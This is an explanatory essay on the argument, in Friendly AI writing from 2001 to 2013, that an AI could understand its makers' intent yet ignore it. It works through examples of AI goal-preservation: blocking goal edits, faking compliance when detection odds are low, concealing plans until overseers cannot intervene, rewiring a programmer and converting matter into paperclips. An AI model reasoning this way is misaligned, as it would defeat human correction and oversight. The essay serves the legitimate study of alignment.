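# The argument that an AI would know what its makers meant and not care, in Friendly AI writing from 2001 to 2013

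## What does it mean to say an AI would know but not care?

Between 2001 and 2013, a small group of writers in and around the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, developed the argument that a very capable AI would follow its instructions even if they failed to capture what its programmers meant. The AI might know that the programmers had meant something else, but that knowledge would not by itself change what it did.

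The argument is a reply to the objection that a machine clever enough to threaten anyone would also be clever enough to understand that "make people happy" does not mean drugging them. Someone who accepts the argument can agree that the machine would understand this, but denies that understanding it is enough to make the machine act on it.

### The institute, its expectations and its texts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing runs through the whole period, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. They wanted to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people. According to MIRI's own history, between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem in itself, and most of the institute's research turned to it. The institute adopted its current name in 2013. MIRI (2013) explained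 that the change would keep people from confusing it with Singularity University, which had taken over its annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

The institute called its subject Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined a Friendly AI by its outward behavior, as one that benefits humans, does not harm them, and is advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The term does not imply an inner copy of human friendship. It also refers to the study of how to build such an AI. The later texts add the term artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can reason and act across many domains as people can.

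Yudkowsky expected programmers to build the first such machine by writing a "seed AI", a program that understands and improves its own design. Each improvement would make it better at making the next. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the result an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought the most likely course was a "hard takeoff", in which the AI goes from human level or below to far above it within days or hours. A single machine would then have, at least potentially, almost absolute physical power over the world.

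If this expectation is right, mistakes are more serious. Programmers who find a wrong goal in ordinary software can correct it the following week, but during a hard takeoff they might not have that long. Yudkowsky therefore advised planning as if the first version must contain no unrecoverable errors. The argument about knowing and caring does not depend on speed, though, because an AI that took thirty years to surpass its makers could also understand what they meant and ignore it.

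The main texts are these:

- 2001: *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design document, and the short introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001).
- 2004: Yudkowsky's proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", on which an AI would pursue what people would want if they knew more and thought better.
- 2007 and 2008: Yudkowsky's blog essays, among them *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007).
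- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2006) is an earlier draft.
- 2010 to 2012: a run of papers from the institute, beginning with the one by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.
- 2013: Rob Bensinger's post "The genie knows, but doesn't care", which gave the argument its best-known wording.

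### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the reasoning is short.

1. An AI chooses its actions by its goal system, the part of it that determines which outcomes it acts to bring about.
2. Greater intelligence improves the AI's beliefs. These include its beliefs about its makers, and about what they meant when they wrote its goals.
3. A belief changes what the AI does only through the goals it already has.
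4. So understanding what its makers meant does not, on its own, lead the AI to do it.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. In 2001, Yudkowsky used the example of a sponge to illustrate how goals relate to beliefs. A mind that wants a wet sponge, and believes that fire makes sponges wet, will set the sponge on fire. If it is taught better, it will use water instead, but it will still want a wet sponge. The 2001 document calls the wet sponge a supergoal, something the mind wants for its own sake. Dipping the sponge in water is a subgoal, which the mind wants only because it expects this to produce a wet sponge. New information can create or remove subgoals, but it can change a supergoal only if the designers have built in a way for that to happen.

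People do not obviously keep their goals separate from their beliefs. Someone who learns that a careless remark hurt a friend will often start to care about something they had not considered before, and it is hard to tell whether they have acquired a new goal or discovered a consequence of an old one. Yudkowsky thought human goals were so tangled that nobody could identify the level at which a person's supergoals sit. The argument therefore describes a more orderly mind than any we know. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim behind it the orthogonality thesis. It holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers would build, so a critic can accept it and still doubt that real AI systems would keep their goals and beliefs so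 separate.

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected step 1 to hold because, he argued, a mind has to act coherently to get anything done. An AI could in principle take whichever option came first alphabetically, but its actions would cancel one another out. He wrote that, as far as anyone knew, coherent behavior required a model of reality and of each action's consequences. This argument supports the view that a capable AI will have goals of some sort more strongly than the view that those goals will stay fixed while everything else in the machine improves.

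### The same argument as a formula

The later texts mostly replace supergoals with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. The AI then follows the standard recipe of decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces through a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella:

choose the action *a* that maximizes Σₛ P(*s* | *a*, evidence) × U(*s*)

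Here *s* is a possible outcome. P(*s* | *a*, evidence) is the probability the AI assigns to *s* if it takes action *a*, given everything it has learned, and U(*s*) is the score of *s*. For each action, the AI multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total.

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky illustrated this with a man whose sister is sick. He assigns a utility of 1 to her survival and 0 to her death. She lives with probability 0.9 if he gives her penicillin and 0.3 if he doesn't, so the expected utilities are also 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives it to her. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, the probabilities would reverse and he would keep it away from her, but the utilities of her survival and death would stay the same. Yudkowsky called this a sketch, useless as an efficient way of making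 decisions in the real world, but valued it because it distinguished terminal from instrumental values, both of which English calls "wants".

What the programmers wanted is a fact about people, which the AI can learn from their messages, the comments in their code or their discomfort at a demonstration. In the sketch, this evidence changes P. U takes only an outcome and returns a number, so it returns the same number for the same outcome however much the AI learns about its makers.

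In an illustration with made-up numbers, an AI runs a factory, and its utility function U counts only paperclips. Plan A is to run the factory as the owners intended, which yields 10⁶ paperclips for certain. Plan B is to seize every resource within reach and turn it into paperclips, which yields 10¹² paperclips with probability 0.9 and otherwise none.

- Plan A: 1 × 10⁶ = 10⁶
- Plan B: 0.9 × 10¹² + 0.1 × 0 = 9 × 10¹¹

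Plan B scores 900,000 times higher, so the AI picks it even when it is 99.9% sure its makers would hate the plan. That probability doesn't enter the calculation, because an outcome with 10¹² paperclips scores the same whether the makers are horrified or delighted.

The makers' disapproval matters to the AI's choice once they might act on it. Let *q* be the chance that they stop plan B before it produces anything. Plan B is then worth (1 − *q*) × 9 × 10¹¹, which is less than plan A only when *q* exceeds about 0.9999989, so the AI goes ahead unless it is almost certain to be stopped. It would do even better with a version of plan B that kept the makers unaware until they could no longer interfere, and understanding their wishes well would help it find one. *AI risk*, a short summary on the community blog LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion, that a weak AI with dangerous goals has a motive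 to reassure everyone, since it will achieve nothing if someone turns it off.

The makers also can't count on correcting U afterwards, because the AI would judge the consequences of any attempt to rewrite its goals by the goals it has now. *What is Friendly AI?* gives the example of an AI whose absolute supergoal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists having its goal changed, because its altered future self would paint fewer green cars. According to the article, designers can avoid this with a modest amount of work if they do it in advance.

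Programmers can still write a U that refers to their own wishes. Suppose U counts only paperclips the makers would approve of, and they certainly approve of plan A. The 0.999 now affects the scores. But plan B still has a 0.001 chance of approval, so it scores 0.001 × 9 × 10¹¹, or 9 × 10⁸, which is 900 times the score of plan A. This AI cares about approval, but it chooses plan B for a small chance of getting it. To prevent this, the programmers have to make unwanted paperclips count as a loss. If each one subtracts as much as a wanted one adds, plan B scores about −9 × 10¹¹ and the AI runs the factory as intended. So an AI can care about its makers' wishes, but what it does depends on the exact form that caring takes.

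### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that an AI does the wrong thing because its makers failed to get their meaning across can describe quite different situations, and the texts often shift between them without marking the change.

In a misunderstanding failure, the AI does not grasp what people meant. An example is the golem of folklore, a made creature that takes its orders literally. Yudkowsky mentioned one in 2001 that digs a ditch ten miles long because nobody told it to stop. In the formula, the fault is in P, because the golem is wrong about what its master wants. Such faults should become rarer as an AI grows more intelligent.

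In an indifference failure, the AI has an accurate picture of its makers, but U gives it no reason to act on that picture. More intelligence does not help and can make things worse, as the paperclip factory shows. The AI need not bear anyone ill will, either. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) says "The AI does not love you, nor does it hate you," then points out that people are made of atoms the AI could use for something else. Almost any goal, including a kind one, takes matter and energy to achieve, so an indifferent AI still competes with people for what they need.

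The remaining claim is that people cannot write down what they want. MIRI splits this claim into two theses and keeps both separate from orthogonality. The first is that human values are complex, meaning that even an idealized version of them would take a very long description. The second is that they are fragile. A set of values that is 90% right might lose nearly everything, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of Yudkowsky's phone number does not reach someone who is 90% similar to him. For example, an alien species with almost all of our values but much less capacity for boredom might spend most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience with slightly different pixel colors.

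The pessimistic conclusion requires both that an AI would be indifferent to its makers' unspoken intentions and that people cannot state their values fully and correctly. If they could, the AI's indifference would do little harm. And if programmers could reliably give an AI the goal of doing what they meant, they could leave it to work out their complex values, since it is assumed to be better at research than they are. But "what we meant" may be no easier to write into a goal system than the values themselves.

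*AI risk*, which probably dates from 2014, moves through all three in quick succession. It imagines a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful, and reduces spam by killing the spammers, or everyone. The summary first warns that such an alien mind may not interpret things as we would, which sounds like misunderstanding. It then says that people would have to spell out every implicit limit in computer code, a task that comes close to solving the philosophy of human value. A paragraph later, it says the filter may understand perfectly that "filter out the spam" included "don't kill everyone", but has no motivation to comply. A reader could take any of these as the point of the example.

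An AI that reads human intentions well would be evidence against the prediction of misunderstanding, but not against the claim about indifference, which already assumes that the AI understands what people mean. It is harder to say how such an AI affects the claim about writing values down. The AI would contain, somewhere inside it, a good account of what people want, but this would make the programmers' task easier only if they could get its goals to refer to that account.

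## How did the 2001 design document picture an AI pursuing the wrong goal?

*Creating Friendly AI* contains a clear case of an AI that knows what its programmer meant and does something else anyway. It follows long chapters in which Yudkowsky told his readers that most of what they feared from AI would not happen. The fears he dismissed included most stories about machines that take orders too literally.

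Yudkowsky was writing for people who had raised such fears with him on mailing lists for years, and he collected their questions in an appendix. He announced a draft in April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), and asked readers to check the appendix before sending comments. The draft's table of contents already lists both the interlude that plays down literal-minded AIs and the one in which an AI ignores what its programmer meant, so neither seems to have been added later to correct the other.

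### Why an AI would not resent its makers

Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". People have evolved instincts for guessing what other minds will do, and the instincts work because those minds have always been human. When people apply them to an AI, they imagine motives that nobody gave it. An emotion like anger depends on many parts working together, which natural selection took millions of years to build. Yudkowsky wrote that these parts would not appear in source code by themselves.

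His longest example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched feels a rush of adrenaline and makes a fist. A young AI has no such reflex and might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. With a little more experience of humans, it might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself every so often. To think of hitting back, it would have to work out that the attacker was aiming at *it*, not at its memory chips or the city traffic it was directing, and that hitting back makes people less likely to attack again. If it got that far, it would treat hitting back as a subgoal, to be dropped whenever it did not serve the AI's supergoals.

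People often replied that the AI would find retaliation useful and turn it into an instinct to save time. Yudkowsky thought this made sense only for humans. Brain cells fire about 200 times a second, so people need instincts, but a processor running two billion steps a second can go through the reasons again each time. Building in the instinct would make the AI perhaps 1% faster, but the AI would then retaliate even when that damaged its current goals.

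Yudkowsky also traced selfishness and rebellion to evolution. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so evolved minds care first about themselves, but a designer would have to add that concern to an AI. Our ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped decide who got the food and the best mates, and they evolved to resent low status and to want to replace the chief. An AI has no such ancestors, so it would not inherit these feelings. Yudkowsky guaranteed that even an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would not make a speech about how humans had had their time.

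This argument concerns behavior that arises in a program spontaneously. In a footnote, Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly stupid AI might pick up the idea of punching back from human literature, though he thought it might just as easily burst into tears. Today's language models learn much of their behavior from human writing, so the comparison with pizza is less reassuring about them than about the seed AI he had in mind.

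By the same argument, if an AI does not develop resentment on its own, it also does not develop the wish to do what someone meant. *What is Friendly AI?* treats expecting either one as a parallel error. People who expect hostility guard against the wrong malfunctions, while people who expect human good sense think they can specify some arbitrary set of goals "and then walk away". Any AI capable of serious harm will be able to learn facts, so the open question, according to the article, is "whether the AI has the desire to learn" about its own goals.

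Yudkowsky divided the task of building a Friendly AI into three problems. "Content" was getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly, "acquisition" was building an AI that can learn what counts as Friendly, and "structure" was building one that wants to learn it. He thought acquisition was probably harder than structure, but that AI researchers would have to solve it anyway before any machine was intelligent enough to need Friendliness. Only structure, in his view, was a problem unique to Friendly AI.

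### Wishes granted to the letter

Much of the talk about rogue AI at the time followed the plot of older stories in which someone makes a wish and gets exactly what they asked for. Yudkowsky called this the Devil's Contract problem. He pictured a wish as a region in the space of possible interpretations. Readings that fulfill both the letter and the spirit of the wish cluster tightly near the center, and readings that fulfill only the letter lie around the edges.

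He described two ways a request could be given an extreme interpretation. In the "diabolic" version, the being that grants the wish has wishes of its own and resents taking orders. It must obey the words, so it picks the reading that suits it, and a man who asks for renewed youth becomes an infant. In the "golemic" version, the servant bears no grudge but cannot tell a good reading from a bad one, so it picks one at random. Asked to polish the dishes, it polishes them until they are paper-thin.

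Neither of these is an indifference failure. The djinn knows what the man meant, but it is hostile, and Yudkowsky had just argued that hostility of that sort does not arise by itself. The golem is not hostile, but it doesn't know what its master meant. A servant that understands the wish perfectly and has no feelings about it either way is missing from the pair. (In 2012 the institute's writers would give the golem a genie's powers and call it a "Golem Genie".)

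The text does leave room for such a servant. Yudkowsky wrote that some of the better speculations concern an AI that ends up with an unforeseen "pre-existing tendency" unlike anything human. An AI whose goal takes no account of the person giving the order would fit that description. But he gave the possibility only half a sentence and no example before returning to his complaint that most of the speculation was "diabolic fairy tales".

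His glossary says that people raised the Devil's Contract "far too often given its relative severity and probability". He was tired of debates in which one side drafted a wish with endless subclauses and the other asked what would happen if the AI took it to mean something dreadful. He observed that the question only works because everyone in the room agrees that the outcome would be dreadful. That agreement gives programmers something to aim for, though he added that whether they could achieve it was a separate question.

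Yudkowsky also offered an everyday counterexample. When we decide to cross the street, we do not worry that we will take "crossing" to mean paving it over, or that we will turn the whole universe into crossable streets. So minds can avoid the problem, and they routinely do. But the person who decides to cross the street also interprets that decision, and the other things they want, such as getting to the shop and not being late for dinner, rule out the silly readings. Someone else's order comes without those other wants. Yudkowsky wrote that a mind will read its own wishes correctly, but he did not extend that trust to wishes people "try to impose upon the Other". The example therefore shows that an AI could be free of the problem if it wanted what its programmers want, but not that an AI which merely hears their orders would be.

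### Mistakes that intelligence cures

Yudkowsky gave another reason for not worrying about absurd disasters. It seemed intuitively obvious to him that a superintelligent AI would not make the "blindingly obvious mistakes" people usually described. On its own, this sounds like the objection that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to make such mistakes.

The remark comes from a passage on what he called non-malicious mistakes, in which an AI fails to achieve its *own* supergoals, as when someone puts on their shoes before their socks. An AI that efficiently pursues a supergoal nobody should have given it is not making a mistake of this kind. He expected non-malicious mistakes to become rarer as the AI grew more intelligent. He also expected perhaps a hundred innocent mistakes before the first one that affected Friendliness, which would give the programmers warning.

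He did not want designers to rely on his intuition, even about ordinary blunders. He asked them to be "conservative", like a bridge engineer who plans for ten times the expected traffic and assumes that most of it is heavy trucks. In his "Nightmare Scenario", a young AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole goal system. The AI makes the error before it is intelligent enough to find it, but the damage shows only once the AI is intelligent enough to hide it from the programmers.

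In the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, someone asks an AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved statement about prime numbers. To get more computing power, the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", material arranged to compute, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky recalled hearing the story from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He thought it could happen in two ways, and the example shows why it matters where the error lies.

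The AI might want to be Friendly and be working on the proof as a favor to somebody. In that case it has made a mistake, because it has probably killed the person who wanted the proof. Yudkowsky thought such mistakes were fairly easy to prevent. A simple check on how many grams of matter a plan affects would prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences, and an AI able to dismantle the solar system would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so was not Friendly.

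The programmers might instead have made the proof itself a supergoal, perhaps the only one. In that case the AI is not making a mistake, so thinking harder will not help. The programmers have given it one of their own subgoals without the context. A person who wants the proof also wants someone to be there to read it, and would not kill six billion people to get it, but the AI has been given neither of these preferences. Yudkowsky called this error "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he reported that milder forms of it were among the more common proposals from people who wanted to control AI and thought that making a rule a supergoal would strengthen it.

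His smaller example is an AI with the supergoal of reducing traffic congestion, which might start running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. He described it as an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", not a fanatic. Telling the AI that this is bad would change nothing unless its goals gave it some reason to care about pedestrians, although his wording suggests that it only needs to be told.

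He came closest to a general statement of indifference in a list of "convergent" subgoals, steps that are useful for many different supergoals. One of them is converting all available matter, including human bodies, into computers or machinery. The AI would do this even for a tiny gain, he wrote, "in the absence of any goal content that notices the current configuration". People are therefore safe only if something in the AI's goals takes them into account. He stressed that this subgoal could not override Friendliness in a Friendly AI, and used it mainly as a reason to make sure that the first superintelligence was Friendly.

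### "So what? Off we go!"

In an interlude called "Why Structure Matters", Yudkowsky gave the mistake to a more sympathetic programmer than the reckless ones in the Riemann story. This programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy. The AI immediately agrees and says it will transform the universe into copies of him. He says that this is not what he meant and starts to ask it to revise its goal system. The AI replies that revising its goals would greatly reduce the chance of filling the universe with copies of him. When he protests that this isn't what he meant by "love", the AI answers, "So what?" and then, "Off we go!"

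This is Scenario 1 of four, and it begins as a golem story because the AI has misread a word. When the programmer corrects it, the AI doesn't dispute the correction. It now knows what he meant, or at least that he did not mean this. The failure changed from misunderstanding to indifference when the goal became fixed. A more intelligent AI would probably have understood "love" the first time, but Yudkowsky expected programmers to begin teaching a seed AI while it was still "young" and understood little. If its supergoals are already beyond correction by the time it understands more, that understanding will not fix them.

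The scenario is a joke and proves nothing by itself. The reasoning behind it comes a few pages later, as a small calculation. Suppose an AI has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and regards them as "correct by definition". The programmers want to remove G3. The AI compares two futures:

- It blocks the change. Its future self works toward G1, G2 and G3, so this future fulfills 3 of its 3 current supergoals.
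- It allows the change. Its future self works toward G1 and G2 only, so this future fulfills 2 of the 3.

Three is more than two, so the AI blocks the change. Like the AI that wanted to paint cars green, it counts only by its present goals, so it does not matter that its future self would be content with two out of two. The programmers' reasons do not affect the count either, so the AI blocks the change even if it knows that G3 was a typing error.

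The count is crude, since it treats each goal as either met or not met and ignores the effort that dropping G3 might free for the other two. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these simplifications. An AI that scores futures by its present goals will expect the highest score from a successor that tries to maximize that score. An equally able successor with a different aim might happen to do as well, but the AI has no reason to expect it to do better.

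This can fail when people react to what the AI wants. Yudkowsky noted in a footnote that if the programmers threaten to destroy the AI unless it changes its goals, giving in may be rational. In the example's terms, refusing would score 0, assuming nobody else would pursue the AI's goals, and giving in would score 2. He added that cheating would be even more rational if the AI thought it could get away with it. Pretending to give in would score 3 if it worked and 0 if it failed, so with these numbers the AI should cheat whenever its chance of being caught is below one in three.

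In this calculation, the AI resists its makers without pride, fear of death, or any of the other feelings that make people resist, which is consistent with the chapters on anthropomorphism. The same reasoning applies to good goals. In the appendix, Yudkowsky asked why Gandhi did not become evil when he was free to, and answered that Gandhi cared about people, and people would have been hurt. An AI that judges a change of goals by its current goals would keep a good goal for the same reason that it would resist programmers trying to remove a bad one.

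Subgoals, as in the sponge example, change with the AI's beliefs. The AI can see that it would lose nothing by dropping a subgoal that doesn't work, so it has no motive to avoid finding out that it doesn't work. An AI that would resist changes to its supergoals might therefore accept every correction to its beliefs and plans. Programmers who had made only those corrections would have learned little about how it would respond if they tried to change its supergoals.

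### Rewiring the programmer

An obvious fix is to put the programmer's wishes into the goal system. In Scenario 2 someone has added a goal above the others, which Yudkowsky called a "meta-supergoal". The AI is again about to fill the universe with copies of the programmer, but this time it accepts the correction. It concludes that its real supergoal must be to maximize the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. Loving its mommy and daddy was only a subgoal of that, and it calls itself foolish for following a subgoal blindly. The programmer says this sounds about right.

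The AI then proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction, and to convert whole galaxies into brain matter that is satisfied with AI. He objects that the important thing was what he was satisfied *with*, not the satisfaction itself, and that altering those things defeats the purpose. The AI replies that it can see why he is dissatisfied with this line of thought, but that he need not worry because he will soon be completely satisfied with it.

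This AI understands its programmer better than the one in Scenario 1 does. It understands his objection and cares about his reaction, which it is trying to maximize, but it doesn't care about what that reaction was supposed to indicate. As long as the AI can't alter the programmer's mind directly, it can satisfy him only by doing things he likes. Once it can, it can satisfy him without doing those things, and its goal favors his satisfaction over what the satisfaction was supposed to indicate.

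Yudkowsky took this as a warning to anyone building supergoals that programmers could adjust. Unless they defined the system very carefully, the adjustable goals would be stand-ins for whatever signal adjusted them. The AI would then treat the signal as correct by definition, which would recreate the problem of Scenario 1 one level up. In the two remaining scenarios, he added features of his own design until the AI asked the programmer what he had meant before doing anything to the universe.

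## How was the 2001 design supposed to make an AI follow its programmers' intent?

Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that would never regard its supergoals as finished. It would treat whatever its programmers typed as evidence about what its goals ought to be, and would expect some of that evidence to be wrong. Yudkowsky wrote that any AI that learns can correct mistakes in its subgoals, and that a seed AI can also correct its own code. He wanted one that could also correct its supergoals, its goal system's architecture, and the philosophy behind both.

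The AI was supposed to respect its programmers' intentions, including their intention that it should outgrow their personal opinions, but not to take orders from them. Once mature, it would refuse any request from them that it would refuse from a stranger. The design has three parts, each of which Yudkowsky called a "semantics" because it governs how the AI interprets the contents of its own goal system.

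### Goals as guesses

Under external reference semantics, the AI's supergoals are hypotheses about something outside it. Suppose the AI stores its goal under the label "Friendliness", and the description stored there reads "fulfill requests, don't violate volitions" (a volition being, roughly, what a person wants for themselves). The AI could think of its aim in three ways:

- It is trying to achieve whatever is stored under the label.
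- It is trying to achieve the description.
- It is trying to achieve something in the outside world that the description approximates.

An AI that aims at whatever is stored under the label can succeed by replacing the stored description with one that is easier to satisfy. It can foresee that, after the swap, it would completely achieve what the label contains. Yudkowsky called this a wireheading error, meaning that the AI pursues the sign of success instead of success itself.

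An AI that aims at the description has no reason to switch to an easier goal, because a future in which it pursues one does not fit the description. It also resists its programmers' attempts to improve the description, because a future in which they have done so doesn't fit the original either. The AI that said "So what?" in Scenario 1 works this way.

An AI that treats its description of Friendliness as an approximation avoids both problems. A seed AI could edit its concept of the sky to make it green, but the sky would stay the same color. Likewise, editing its description of Friendliness would not change what Friendliness is, so the AI would gain nothing by doing so. A correction from the programmers, however, gives the AI information about what it is trying to achieve.

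How far the AI should change its mind depends on how reliable it thinks the programmers are. In the document's worked example, the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly, and it has expectations about what the programmer will say in either case. Yudkowsky spread these over 100,000 possible worlds:

| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing | Total |
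|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer says that X is Friendly, only the worlds in that column remain possible. X is Friendly in 72,000 of those 72,100 worlds, so the AI's confidence rises from 90% to 99.86%. If the programmer instead says that X is unFriendly, that one statement reverses the AI's opinion, and it becomes 99.90% sure that X is unFriendly (9,000 out of 9,009 worlds).

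The programmer's silence is also evidence. The programmer is silent in 18,891 worlds, and X is Friendly in 17,991 of them, or 95.24%. This programmer is more likely to speak up about something unFriendly, and so stays silent in only 9% of the unFriendly worlds but about 20% of the Friendly ones. The inference holds only if the programmer knows about X, so the AI can infer nothing from silence about a plan it has never mentioned.

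These figures reverse the result of the earlier calculation, in which an AI with three fixed supergoals refused to give up G3. Suppose the AI is instead 90% sure that G3 is part of Friendliness, and the programmer says it is not. The AI's confidence in G3 then falls to about 0.1%, according to the table. If it blocked the removal of G3, it would be working toward something that is almost certainly not its goal.

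The AI also has to act while it is still unsure whether its current description of Friendliness is correct. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. The chance could be higher because a plan might be Friendly even if the description is wrong. Doubt about the description usually doesn't affect the AI's choice, because it lowers every plan's score in the same proportion. It does matter when one of the plans would prevent the AI from learning more.

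To show why an AI would ask its programmers what Friendliness is, Yudkowsky supposed that it might be either X or Y. The AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't. These odds are the same whether the answer is X or Y, so the AI can see that it should ask without knowing which is right. It has a similar reason to avoid anything that would stop it from asking later.

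The AI therefore asks because it wants to get Friendliness right, whereas the AI in Scenario 2 asks because it wants the programmer to be satisfied. Under external reference semantics, the programmer's statement "X is Friendly" is evidence to the AI only because the programmer's knowledge caused it. If the AI rewired the programmer to say it, the statement would have a different cause and would no longer be evidence.

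### Why the AI would believe its programmers

The 2001 design assumes that the AI believes its programmers know what Friendliness is. A young AI believes this because the programmers typed it in. Yudkowsky admitted that this is unavoidably circular, but he thought it did no harm as long as the programmers really were reliable. For example, if they give each of 100 statements a 95% chance of being true, and 95 turn out to be true, the AI was right to believe the programmers.

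The circularity limits how far the AI can trust its programmers. Untrustworthy programmers would also say that they were trustworthy, so saying it cannot remove a doubt that the AI has picked up elsewhere. Suppose the AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are too self-deceived to be relied on. No assurance of theirs can then make it more than 99.8% confident. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because if they claim 99% confidence for statements that prove true only 95% of the time, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 95%.

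A deliberate lie would do more damage than an honest mistake, because programmers who lied about one thing might also have tampered with the methods the AI would use to catch them, including its source code. Yudkowsky called the discovery of deception on this scale a "philosophical crisis", in which the AI loses most of its reasons for believing anything it was told about its purpose.

The AI can judge the programmers' record by testing their statements about the world for itself. Their statements about Friendliness are harder to test, because at this stage the programmers are the only source. In a footnote offered as a joke "edged with adrenaline", Yudkowsky pictured a superintelligence that gives its makers a 1% chance of being right and follows their statements anyway, since it has "absolutely nothing else to do".

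### The reasons behind the programmers' judgments

An intelligent AI will eventually ask how the programmers know about Friendliness. The second part of the design, shaper/anchor semantics, lets the AI look for the answer by examining what caused the programmers' statements. A "shaper" is anything that helps produce a person's moral judgments, including principles they would state and habits of thought they have never noticed.

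Yudkowsky gave the example of a proposal to give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would reject it at once and, if pressed for a reason, might say that everybody counts equally. He traced that principle to a pressure toward "moral symmetry", the expectation that anyone who gets exceptional treatment must have some exceptional quality to justify it, and traced that in turn to the more general habit of expecting everything to have a cause. An AI that learned these shapers, rather than only the verdict on P, could also judge a proposal about surnames beginning with Q.

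Knowing the shapers would also let the AI correct its programmers. An early example in the document is set on an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer there tells an AI that cars should keep left, and the AI finds that this opinion rests on a false belief that the left is safer. The AI would keep the programmer's goal of fewer accidents, correct the belief, and send the cars to the right, despite what the programmer said.

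People often can't give all their reasons for a judgment, so the design has "anchors", judgments whose causes the AI does not fully know. A programmer might say that some action is bad, give a reason, and add that there may be others. If the stated reason turns out to be a fallacy, the AI still considers that there may be a valid reason nobody has put into words, and looks for it by asking questions or by reasoning about how people think. A superintelligence could in theory scan the programmer's brain without harming it. Yudkowsky mentioned this to make the point that the causes of a judgment are physical facts, which an AI could discover like any others.

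Yudkowsky warned programmers not to use anchors to make a rule stronger. If they marked everything that worried them as an anchor, the AI would correctly infer that they had done so out of nervousness. If it then decided that the nervousness was unjustified, it would discount all the anchors together.

The AI would not try to satisfy shapers, which are causes of its goals, the way it tries to satisfy the goals themselves. Moral symmetry is one such shaper, so making the universe, or people's brains, more symmetrical would accomplish nothing. Yudkowsky conceded that a badly built version might still manipulate humanity's moral beliefs as a means to some later satisfaction.

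In *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a reply to a reader called Anand on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) described how an AI might trace its programmers' judgments back by modeling the thoughts behind their statements. Most of those thoughts would be peculiar to one person, but some might depend on an emotion that all humans share, such as pleasure in helping others. The AI could then ask what the programmer would conclude if that emotion were stronger. If the programmers recognized the result as a better philosophy than their own, the AI might tentatively decide that their statements had been moral *because* they were altruistic, and would then rely on altruism more than on the programmers.

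The structure was meant to make it irrelevant who the programmers were. Yudkowsky summed it up as an instruction to "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." But he wrote in the 2001 document that a young AI's guesses about shapers would probably be useless, or right only by coincidence, and that this might still be true when a hard takeoff first became possible.

### The AI as a botched piece of work

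Shapers help the AI correct its goals, but the programmers might also have made a mistake in the goal system itself or in the idea of shapers. The third part of the design, causal validity semantics, is meant to address these mistakes.

The 2001 design starts from the example of a typing error. An AI sets out to type "friendly", but something unplanned puts a "q" on the screen after the first two letters. Unless the AI has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q" and carries on. Yudkowsky called the stray letter the effect of an "extraneous cause", one that interfered as the AI carried out its plan.

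He then wanted the AI to see itself as the result of its programmers' plan. A programmer's slip of the finger, a bug, a bit flipped by radiation and a badly conceived goal system are all extraneous causes, because each makes the AI differ from what the programmers intended. The AI should deal with them as it dealt with the "q", by rewriting itself as the programmers should have written it. This applies even to causal validity semantics. If the programmers came to regret having included it, the AI should ideally agree and replace it.

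An AI would have to learn that the programmers' intentions are different from their keystrokes, and a typing error can teach this. A programmer types "You have been Fierndly", corrects it, and explains that a finger slipped. To make sense of this, the AI needs a model in which the programmer has a sentence in mind, something garbles it on the way to the screen, and the programmer notices the error and fixes it. Later lessons would use mistakes in thinking, such as a decision based on a false belief. The AI would learn to ask why a thought was sound rather than assume it was sound because a programmer had it.

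Scenario 3 illustrates this part. The AI is again about to fill the universe with copies of the programmer, and he protests. This time it reasons that its code is supposed to result from what a *sane* version of him would want. It considers his words important because he is usually a good guide to what that version would want, and if he has changed his mind, he has probably learned something. It tells him that it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation, but agrees to revise its goals.

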